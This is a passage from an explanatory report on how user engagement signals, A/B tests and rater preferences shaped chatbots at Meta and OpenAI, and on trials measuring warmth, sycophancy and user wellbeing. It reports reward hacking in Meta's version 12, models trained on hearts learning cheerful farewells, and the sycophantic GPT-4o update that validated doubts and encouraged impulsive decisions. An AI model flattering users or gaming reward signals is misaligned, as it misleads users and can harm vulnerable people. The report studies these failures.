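Product design also affects clicks and replies in ways that have little to do with the quality of an answer. An assistant that ends each answer with a question will get more replies, and a comparison screen that blocks the conversation will get more careless clicks. Testing two models in the same interface removes some of these effects, but a model can also learn on its own to provoke reactions, for example by ending with a warm farewell.

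## Live experiments at Meta and OpenAI

Logs record what users did with one model, but not what they would have done with another. An A/B test gives better evidence of that because it assigns users to versions at random. AI companies rarely publish such tests, but Meta has described two series of them, and OpenAI has explained how a favorable test led it to release a model that it withdrew within days.

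### How Meta combined raters with live tests

*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta improved the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, meaning how often and how much people chat. Engagement can't serve directly as a training reward, because it comes from many people's behavior over several days and not from a single reply. Meta therefore used raters' preferences as the main reward, and live tests to check whether training on them increased use:

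1. Meta samples recent conversations, both from users and from the contractors and staff who test the model internally. Software removes private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, and no character may supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Trained annotators see a character's description and the conversation so far, and choose the more engaging of two replies. For some tasks they chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it arrives.
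3. Researchers fit reward models to these choices. They first discard pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models don't simply learn to count words or emojis.
4. They train the chat model on the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, and then with reinforcement learning.
5. They typically give the new version to 10% of users for a week, while another 10% keep the current one.
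6. The new version's conversations supply material for the next round.

The live tests measured breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engages with the product, averaged over all users in the group. Depth is total engagement, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who engaged at all.

Either measure can mislead on its own. Suppose ten people send 20 messages each, so depth is 20. With a new version, the same ten send 22 each, and five new users send four each. Depth falls to 240 / 15 = 16, although nobody is using the product less.

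Raters' preferences and users' behavior agreed in direction even before the public launch in July 2024. Raters who compared each new version with the previous one chose the new one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. In small live tests of versions 2, 3 and 4, depth rose by 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.1%, though the 2.1% rise could easily have been due to chance. The reward model was supposed to predict raters' choices, but it scored version 3's replies above version 2's in 56.5% of cases, while raters preferred version 3 in 50.4%.

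### Eight versions after launch

Meta released eight more versions between August 2024 and March 2025. The win rate in the table is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's:

| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
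| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions as successes, but the individual estimates are a little less uniform. Breadth and depth each clearly rose in five versions. The estimated change in breadth for version 8 was slightly negative, though well within the margin of error.

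Raters' preferences don't account for all of these gains. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against a text-only version, about as much as version 9's total gain. Version 10 let characters send pictures without being asked, which Meta considers the main reason for that version's gain.

The win rate on users' conversations was a fairly good guide to the live results except for version 12, where it failed badly. Across all eight versions in the table, the win rate correlates at about 0.5 with the change in breadth and 0.1 with the change in depth. Without version 12, the correlations rise to about 0.85 and 0.55. But a developer can't know in advance which version to leave out, and eight versions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

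Raters' labels also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on labels collected up to September 2024 predicted choices in the next three batches with 56% to 58% accuracy for raters who had read finished conversations, and 50% to 51%, no better than guessing, for raters who had chatted with the characters themselves. Once the researchers added the new batches to the training data, accuracy across all the labels reached 75% for readers and 65% for participants. This gap fits the evidence that taking part in a conversation changes how people judge it, but it doesn't prove that participants' preferences are harder to predict, because the two groups judged different conversations.

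A live test confirmed that training on recent prompts helps. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Switching to a better training algorithm raised breadth by about the same amount, 1.5%.

The raters sometimes disagreed, but a reward model could still learn from their labels. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers trained the model on one randomly chosen label per pair. Training raised the model's accuracy only from 59% to 60% when it was tested against single annotators' labels, but from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. The single annotators' labels were too noisy to show most of the improvement.

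### The failure of version 12

Although version 12 had the best score of any version on users' conversations, the live test showed that it was the only one whose users became measurably less engaged. Breadth was unchanged, so an influx of casual users probably doesn't explain the fall in depth. Meta concluded that training had pushed the chat model toward replies unlike those the raters had judged, where the reward model's scores were unreliable, a problem known as reward hacking.

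Random errors in the reward model would only have made the gain smaller. A reward model has to overvalue something users dislike to make conversations worse.

Meta suspected version 12's use of emojis, which its researchers describe as aggressive and say they later reduced by changing the annotation guidelines. But their results show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% of version 10's, so emojis are probably not the full explanation.

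Models can also pick up excess emojis from sources other than raters' tastes, so removing a bias from the labels doesn't always remove it from the model. In another experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the chat model got no reward for using them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chat model imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

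After version 12, Meta adopted a rule that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. A very high win rate is suspicious because, although the new version may be much better, it may instead have learned what the reward model scores highly.

The exact ceiling has little support. Version 11 reached 66.5% and version 14, which came after Meta had set the ceiling, reached 68.1%, and both produced large gains in engagement. Meta's other warning sign, a large gap between the two win rates, fits the results better. Version 12's two rates were 27 points apart, and on internal conversations the reward model scored its replies below the old version's more often than above them. The gap was 11 points for version 14 and three for version 11. This rule also rests on a single failure, but it at least checks whether the improvement carries over to different conversations.

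### Why user signals made a poor reward

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, such as whether they would give it a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictors mostly agreed with the raters' reward model about which version of the chatbot was better. But the researchers judged the predictors unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, because four biases made them easy to exploit.

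Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows it. The predictor therefore scores a long answer higher than a question that could have led to a better one. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, so the predictor gives higher scores to pleasantries and flattery.

The share of positive reactions also depends on what people are doing. Suppose 95% of reactions in romantic role-play are positive, compared with 70% for image requests. A predictor could be right most of the time by recognizing romantic role-play, without learning which of two romantic replies is better. Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. If the user had seemed happy, the chatbot's next reply would get a high score almost regardless of its content.

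These biases matter little when a developer compares two versions on the same prompts, because both versions benefit equally from a cheerful user or a romantic topic. They do harm in training, where the chatbot can learn to say goodbye or stop asking questions. Meta kept the predictors of thumbs-up and continued conversation only as additional scores for choosing which candidate replies to train on.

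### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Another Meta team did put user reactions into the reward, and tested the result on users of the Meta AI chatbot. Han and colleagues chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that users leave on about 0.1% of messages, partly because it correlated with retention. They measured whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how many prompts they sent that day. Users whose share of messages marked with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

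If half of new users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do. But that increase corresponds to a difference of 10 percentage points in the rate of hearts, which is enormous when the average is 0.1%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, raising the average by 28%, to 0.128%, would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Hearts may not have that effect, since people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

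The researchers trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. They used a million examples, chosen so that 10% had received a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

To check whether the model's scores predicted live results, the researchers had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions they had produced in A/B tests. The model therefore predicted Love reactions well, at least for versions that had not been trained to get them. The researchers warn that retention and other long-term signals can be much harder to model.

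They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a reward for helpfulness, from a reward model fitted to annotators' preferences, and another for safety. They differed only in the weight of the reward for hearts. In the live test, users got one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
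|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a separate test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

This is about 1,000 hearts per million prompts for the original version, 1,100 for the moderate one and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

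Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward model's score mean little, because only the differences between scores matter. The aggressive version's score dropped by 0.25 points, which implies, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that annotators would prefer the original version's answers about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. These are predictions from a reward model, since the researchers don't report a direct comparison by annotators.

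So users gave more hearts to a model whose answers raters would probably have liked slightly less. Most of the change was in tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. When users typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. But farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Messages containing "bye" had been about twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so raising their share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts.

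The researchers found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness generally went together, while those for hearts and safety conflicted. A clear, friendly answer can score high on both hearts and helpfulness, but the two competed under optimization pressure because training effort spent on hearts could not also improve helpfulness. The training setup may have made this worse. The researchers applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so nothing penalized a cheerful but useless reply on the prompts for hearts. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, which would let "bye" earn the reward when a user is leaving but not when one has just arrived.

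### GPT-4o and the test that users passed

OpenAI gave user feedback more weight in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and people outside the company noticed that the model had become more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to improve the use of feedback, memory and recent information. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

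The update then went through the company's usual checks. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs ratings, choices between paired responses, and patterns of use. Staff experienced in designing the model's behavior also talked to it. Some said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

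OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the experts' unease. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. That night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

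*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users. The best performer, known internally as HH, won more immediate approval, and people were also more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

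The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI needed a better test if the warning was vague, or needed to give the warning more weight if it was clear.

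The rollback restored a version that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at math, science and coding. An A/B test normally compares a new version with the current one, so if each version is slightly more flattering than the last, no single test will show the total change.

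OpenAI already relied on user choices before this update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, who spoke to people involved in training GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were hardly better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected in anonymous voting on Arena's leaderboard. The approach also considerably increased the number of daily users. Some staff had warned that overusing such feedback could make the model unsafe.

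### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B test looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. OpenAI also limited the influence of user feedback on later training, according to the *Journal* report.

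To make GPT-5, released in August 2025, less sycophantic, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The live test therefore confirmed a drop in sycophancy, which the April test had not been designed to measure.

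Later that year, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described new test sets for sensitive conversations, including one on emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

Many users complained that GPT-5, the less flattering model, was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to the *Journal* report, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals" and gave topping Arena's leaderboard as an example goal. OpenAI said it balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing.

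### What the live tests could detect

Raters predicted use best for Meta's characters, where they judged which reply was more engaging and the live test measured something close to that. Most versions trained on their judgments did engage people more. In the experiment with hearts, annotators had judged helpfulness, and the score based on their judgments fell as users' reactions rose. Raters can apparently predict a particular behavior if a developer asks them about it, but their predictions don't show whether that behavior is worth increasing.

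Because the live tests tracked usage, they revealed the problem with version 12, which people used less, but not the one with GPT-4o, which people used more. An A/B test can detect a harm only if users react against it before the test ends, in a way the company's chosen measures capture. Flattery is particularly likely to go undetected. In experiments described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who received sycophantic advice were more likely to say they would return for more.

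The experts who tested GPT-4o had an advantage over its users. They knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, and the company's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so they could object to praise even if it was pleasant to receive. But this is one case, and it became public because the launch failed. OpenAI hasn't said how often the same team objects to updates that turn out well. If the experts found something slightly off in half of all updates, their objection to this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

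The case also doesn't show that paid raters would have prevented the problem. OpenAI doesn't specify where its main reward came from, so its belief that this reward restrained sycophancy is weak evidence about raters. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models trained on human preferences often favored a convincing sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

Higher engagement is also weak evidence that users benefited. Bing's fault raised the number of searches by giving people worse results, and a chatbot can likewise get more messages by being confusing or hard to leave. A few heavy users can also raise the average. Suppose 990 people send 20 messages each in a week and ten people send 300 each, for an average of 22.8. If those ten double their use, the average rises 13%, to 25.8. That is more than version 14's gain in depth, although the other 99% of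 users behave as before. The extra use might be good for the ten, if they are writing a novel with a favorite character, or bad for them, if they have stopped seeing their friends.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or how many people it helped. But a company that judged ChatGPT by daily use would count these people's long conversations as a success.

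The companies also decided what to reveal. Meta's two papers come from teams describing their own methods, and those teams would have had less reason to write them if every version had failed. The papers give percentage changes in engagement without the underlying amounts, and the graph behind the 0.95 correlation has its numbers removed. OpenAI explained its decision to launch only after users had complained in public, and it has published no figures from the A/B test behind that decision.

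## Trials that compare immediate ratings with later outcomes

The live tests at Meta and OpenAI, including the one for the withdrawn GPT-4o update, measured approval and use but not whether users were better off. Other trials follow people for up to a month or compare their ratings of an assistant with a separate measure of how well it served them.

In these trials, researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of an assistant, paid nearly all of them in money or course credit, and usually set the schedule and the range of topics. Comparing someone's first rating with their twentieth therefore tests the effect of time, but not the effect of payment or of having one's own reason to use an assistant.

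### Setting a model's warmth

Training on PRISM's ratings made a model more "relationship-seeking", meaning more like a friend than a tool. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people talk to such a model for weeks. The researchers varied the warmth of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, without retraining it.

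A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, known as activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it picks the next word. The researchers had language models write about 16,000 examples, each with a warm reply and a distant reply to the same message. The warm replies might joke, claim feelings or personal experiences, or show an interest in the user as a friend would. The researchers then looked for one list of numbers, the steering vector v. Adding it to the activations in a middle layer had to make the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it had to make the distant reply more likely. In the trials, they applied it as

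new activations = original activations + λ × v

with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the model was formal and kept its distance, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at 1 it was at its warmest. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the model's warmth rose steadily with λ, while its replies stayed about equally coherent.

Written instructions could also have made the model warmer, but participants might have overridden them. When simulated users asked for a change of style partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, steering also affected sycophancy. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The warm versions were therefore probably more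 sycophantic too, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were chosen to match the UK census on age, gender and race. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them a version that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one.

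### How ratings changed over four weeks

The table compares the two warm versions (λ of 0.5 and 1) with the two distant ones in the main trial. Participants answered the first three questions after each conversation, the next three every week, and the last at the end of the month.

| Measure | Warm minus distant, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
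| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems or advice | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. With each conversation, their engagingness ratings dropped by 0.17 points and the distant versions' rose by 0.19, which adds up to about 7 points over 19 steps. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the distant versions, and the rest from people tiring of the warm ones. Helpfulness ratings did not converge in this way because the warm versions had no lead in helpfulness.

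Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind companies typically use in training, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. Their results support this for the size of the preference but not its direction. The warm model was 11 points more engaging in the first conversation and still 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so a developer who chose it for engagement after one conversation would have made the same choice after 20. The smaller advantage matters when warmth competes with another quality. If a different change made the model 7 points more engaging and that advantage lasted, the warm version would be the more engaging of the two in the first conversation but the less engaging by the twentieth.

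The participants' ratings also differ from RLHF preference labels because each participant rated one version by itself after a whole conversation, while RLHF raters usually compare single responses side by side. Someone who talks to only one version for a month may start to judge it against what they have come to expect from it, as listeners did when they heard only the best synthetic voices. Ratings from the two groups of participants would then converge even if people still preferred warmth as much as before. Letting participants try both kinds of model at the end of the month would have helped test this.

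Payment may also have affected the result. Participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, and 91% of those who began the conversations stayed to the end. An ordinary user who finds a distant chatbot dull at first may stop using it before growing to like it.

### Attachment without a measurable benefit

Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of about 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access to the model. Their sense of being understood by the model fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, also faster with warmer versions. The version at λ = 0.5, which was not the warmest, was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28.

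The researchers also tested attachment by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. Overall, 44% did so, and the share did not differ significantly between the warm and distant versions. Participants who had talked to a model for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those who had a single session, but the two groups were in separate trials.

Over the weeks, about 23% of participants became sadder at the end of each week's conversations while liking the model less. Kirk and colleagues consider this pattern a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a distant one, one more would show it. This evidence is weaker than the average differences because the researchers classified people by trends in their individual ratings. With only four weekly ratings of sadness, one unusual week could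 change a person's classification.

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Emotional health was the same with warm and distant versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the warm versions (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial therefore rules out an average benefit or harm of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation within a month, but not serious harm to a few people or effects that take longer to appear.

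Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by an average of 2.5 points more than distant ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. Emotional health was slightly lower, by 0.06 standard deviations, among people assigned to emotional topics than among those assigned to policy. People who discussed emotional topics found the model more likeable and engaging at first, but over the month they rated it 4.3 points less helpful. Their emotional health was no worse than that of people who had a single session, so the researchers suspect that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

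### Flattery and relationships with other people

Experiments on sycophancy compare people's approval of responses with possible damage to their relationships. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed their own conflicts with an AI model. Flattery made them feel more in the right by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale and less willing to make amends by 0.49 points, yet it raised their ratings of the responses by about half a point. These results barely changed when the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may partly explain why people were less willing to make amends.

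Those answers came right after the chat, while the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues could detect later effects. The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults, matched to the census, and analyzed data from 1,364 of them. They assigned people to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, a neutral version, a version that challenged them, or no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing each topic from a list designed so that agreement could harm the user. For example, the user might be planning to end a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

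Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

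The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or how they scored on intellectual humility. The three versions of the model also did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. But people in the sycophantic group were more inclined to go to the AI for personal advice. Their preference for friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations).

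People rated conversations with the sycophantic model as more helpful throughout the three weeks and felt increasingly understood by it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less understood by the model each week. The two trials used different models, topics and countries, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A developer who asked users after three weeks what they thought of the sycophantic model would still have received favorable ratings, but would have missed their lower satisfaction with other people.

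Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 other people try all three versions without labels and choose one. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, well above the one third expected by chance.

In another experiment by the same team, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with a sycophantic or neutral model. After a single conversation, the two groups did not differ in how much they blamed the other person, and those who had talked to the sycophantic model were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured a different outcome, willingness to make amends, so the findings don't directly conflict. But in their imagined dilemmas, the non-sycophantic response agreed with forum readers that the user was in the wrong. Part of the difference they found may therefore come from this criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than from the flattery.

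### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Two papers report on the same 28-day trial of ChatGPT, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, so their results are not independent. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, focused on loneliness and dependence. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and analyzed data from 981 who had followed the instructions. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked.

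In the updated report, the researchers found no significant effect of the assigned chatbot conditions. The first version, from March 2025, had reported small effects. For example, people who used either voice ended the month about 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, on a four-point scale. But the researchers had adjusted these estimates for time spent with the chatbot, which was itself affected by the assigned condition. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

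Adjusting for something that happens after random assignment can bias a comparison. Suppose moderately lonely people talk to an expressive voice for ten minutes, while only very lonely people type for that long. Comparing people who spent ten minutes with each version would then make the voice appear to reduce loneliness, even if it had no effect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

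Participants averaged between 1 and 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and those who spent longer were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These associations held after the researchers accounted for people's scores on the same measures early in the trial. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. An experiment that assigned people to different daily time limits could test whether heavy use causes these outcomes.

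Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study whom people want to confide in. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a person, so they could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
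|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The change among all participants could have other causes, such as news about AI during that month. The differences between topics are better evidence because the researchers assigned the topics at random. Adjusted for people's initial answers, the odds of choosing an AI were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and the odds of choosing a person were 44% lower. People who could discuss anything were also more likely to choose an AI than those in the non-personal group, but the difference in choosing a person was not significant.

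These preferences may not match what people later do, and confiding in an AI could be good or bad for them. The sample may also overrepresent people who liked the routine, because the researchers excluded those of the 2,539 enrollees who missed too many daily tasks or surveys.

### Ratings from people who did not choose AI

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments relevant to a difference between raters and users. Users usually choose to talk to an AI, while companies assign raters to do it. The researchers asked participants whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The analysis covered 944 people, and the AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

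People who had asked for an AI and got one rated their conversation highest for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI gave significantly higher ratings than people who talked to human strangers only for satisfaction. An AI judge found no difference in how empathetic the AI's messages to the two groups were, so the difference in their ratings probably came from the people rather than from what the AI wrote.

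Earlier studies found that people rate short empathetic messages from AI higher than those from humans, by about 0.55 standard deviations in one meta-analysis the researchers cite. Most of those studies hid who wrote the messages and didn't let participants choose between an AI and a person. If a company asks raters whether an AI comforts people well, the answer may depend on how many of them would have wanted comfort from an AI. The experiment can't show that choosing itself raises ratings, because the researchers did not randomly assign people's preferences. People who ask for an AI may already like AI more.

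The conversation also affected what people wanted next. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared both among people who had initially wanted an AI and among those who had not. Using a product can therefore change people's preferences, so their initial preferences predict later ones imperfectly.

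### Better writing with a less popular tool

Written work is easier to judge than companionship or advice, which have no agreed measure of success. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, October 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 workers each wrote two professional briefs with help from GPT-5.3. One brief was about a four-day week for city employees, and the other was about hybrid work at a large company.

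For the first brief, the researchers gave 153 of the workers a planning tool. When a worker typed a request, the tool asked who the brief was for, what it should achieve and how much it should cover. It then offered options for the analysis, structure and important considerations before the AI wrote a draft. The other 144 workers used the same chat window and editor without these steps. Everyone wrote the second brief without the tool.

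GPT-5.4 graded the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument and whether the recommendations were feasible. Workers with the planning tool scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief (0.29 standard deviations). On the second brief, without the tool, they still scored 0.07 points higher (0.21 standard deviations). They had also learned to write more specific prompts, which scored 14.4 out of 39 for clarity and structure, compared with 11.1 for the other group's.

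Paid human raters also preferred the work of people who had used the tool. On 107 of the briefs, they scored those workers 0.44 points higher on the first task and 0.43 higher on the second, while GPT-5.4 scored them only about 0.07 higher on each task for the same briefs. The raters saw the briefs with their formatting, but GPT-5.4 was given plain text because the researchers had noticed that headings affected its scores. Headings may have influenced the human raters too, but the largest difference in the raters' scores was in feasibility. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

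Yet workers rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful, on a five-point scale, when they had the planning tool. They also felt less in control and found the task more demanding, rating it 4.7 out of 10 compared with 4.0 without it. A company that relied on users' immediate ratings would have removed the tool, even though raters' judgments of the finished briefs favored keeping it. Kewenig and colleagues liken this to "desirable difficulties" in education, where students learn more from active teaching but feel they have learned less.

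The lower ratings may have been reasonable, because workers spent 28 minutes on the first brief with the tool and 16 without it, and someone with a deadline might prefer a slightly worse brief 12 minutes sooner. The second brief is better evidence of a benefit that workers may have overlooked, because those who had used the tool wrote better briefs in about the same time as the others (11 minutes). They had rated the AI's helpfulness before starting that brief, and the researchers didn't ask again, so nobody knows whether they came to value the tool later.

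The evidence on memory is less certain. Three days later, the researchers asked participants what they had written about, and 159 replied. For the first brief, 65% of those who had used the tool remembered a topic, compared with 46% of the others. For the second, it was 54% compared with 38%. Both differences were statistically significant after adjustment, but the estimates were very imprecise. For the first brief, the odds of remembering were 5.1 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 21). About the same share of each group replied, so dropout is less likely to have caused the difference. But remembering a topic doesn't show that someone understood the work, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

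### Liking an AI's questions and feeling better

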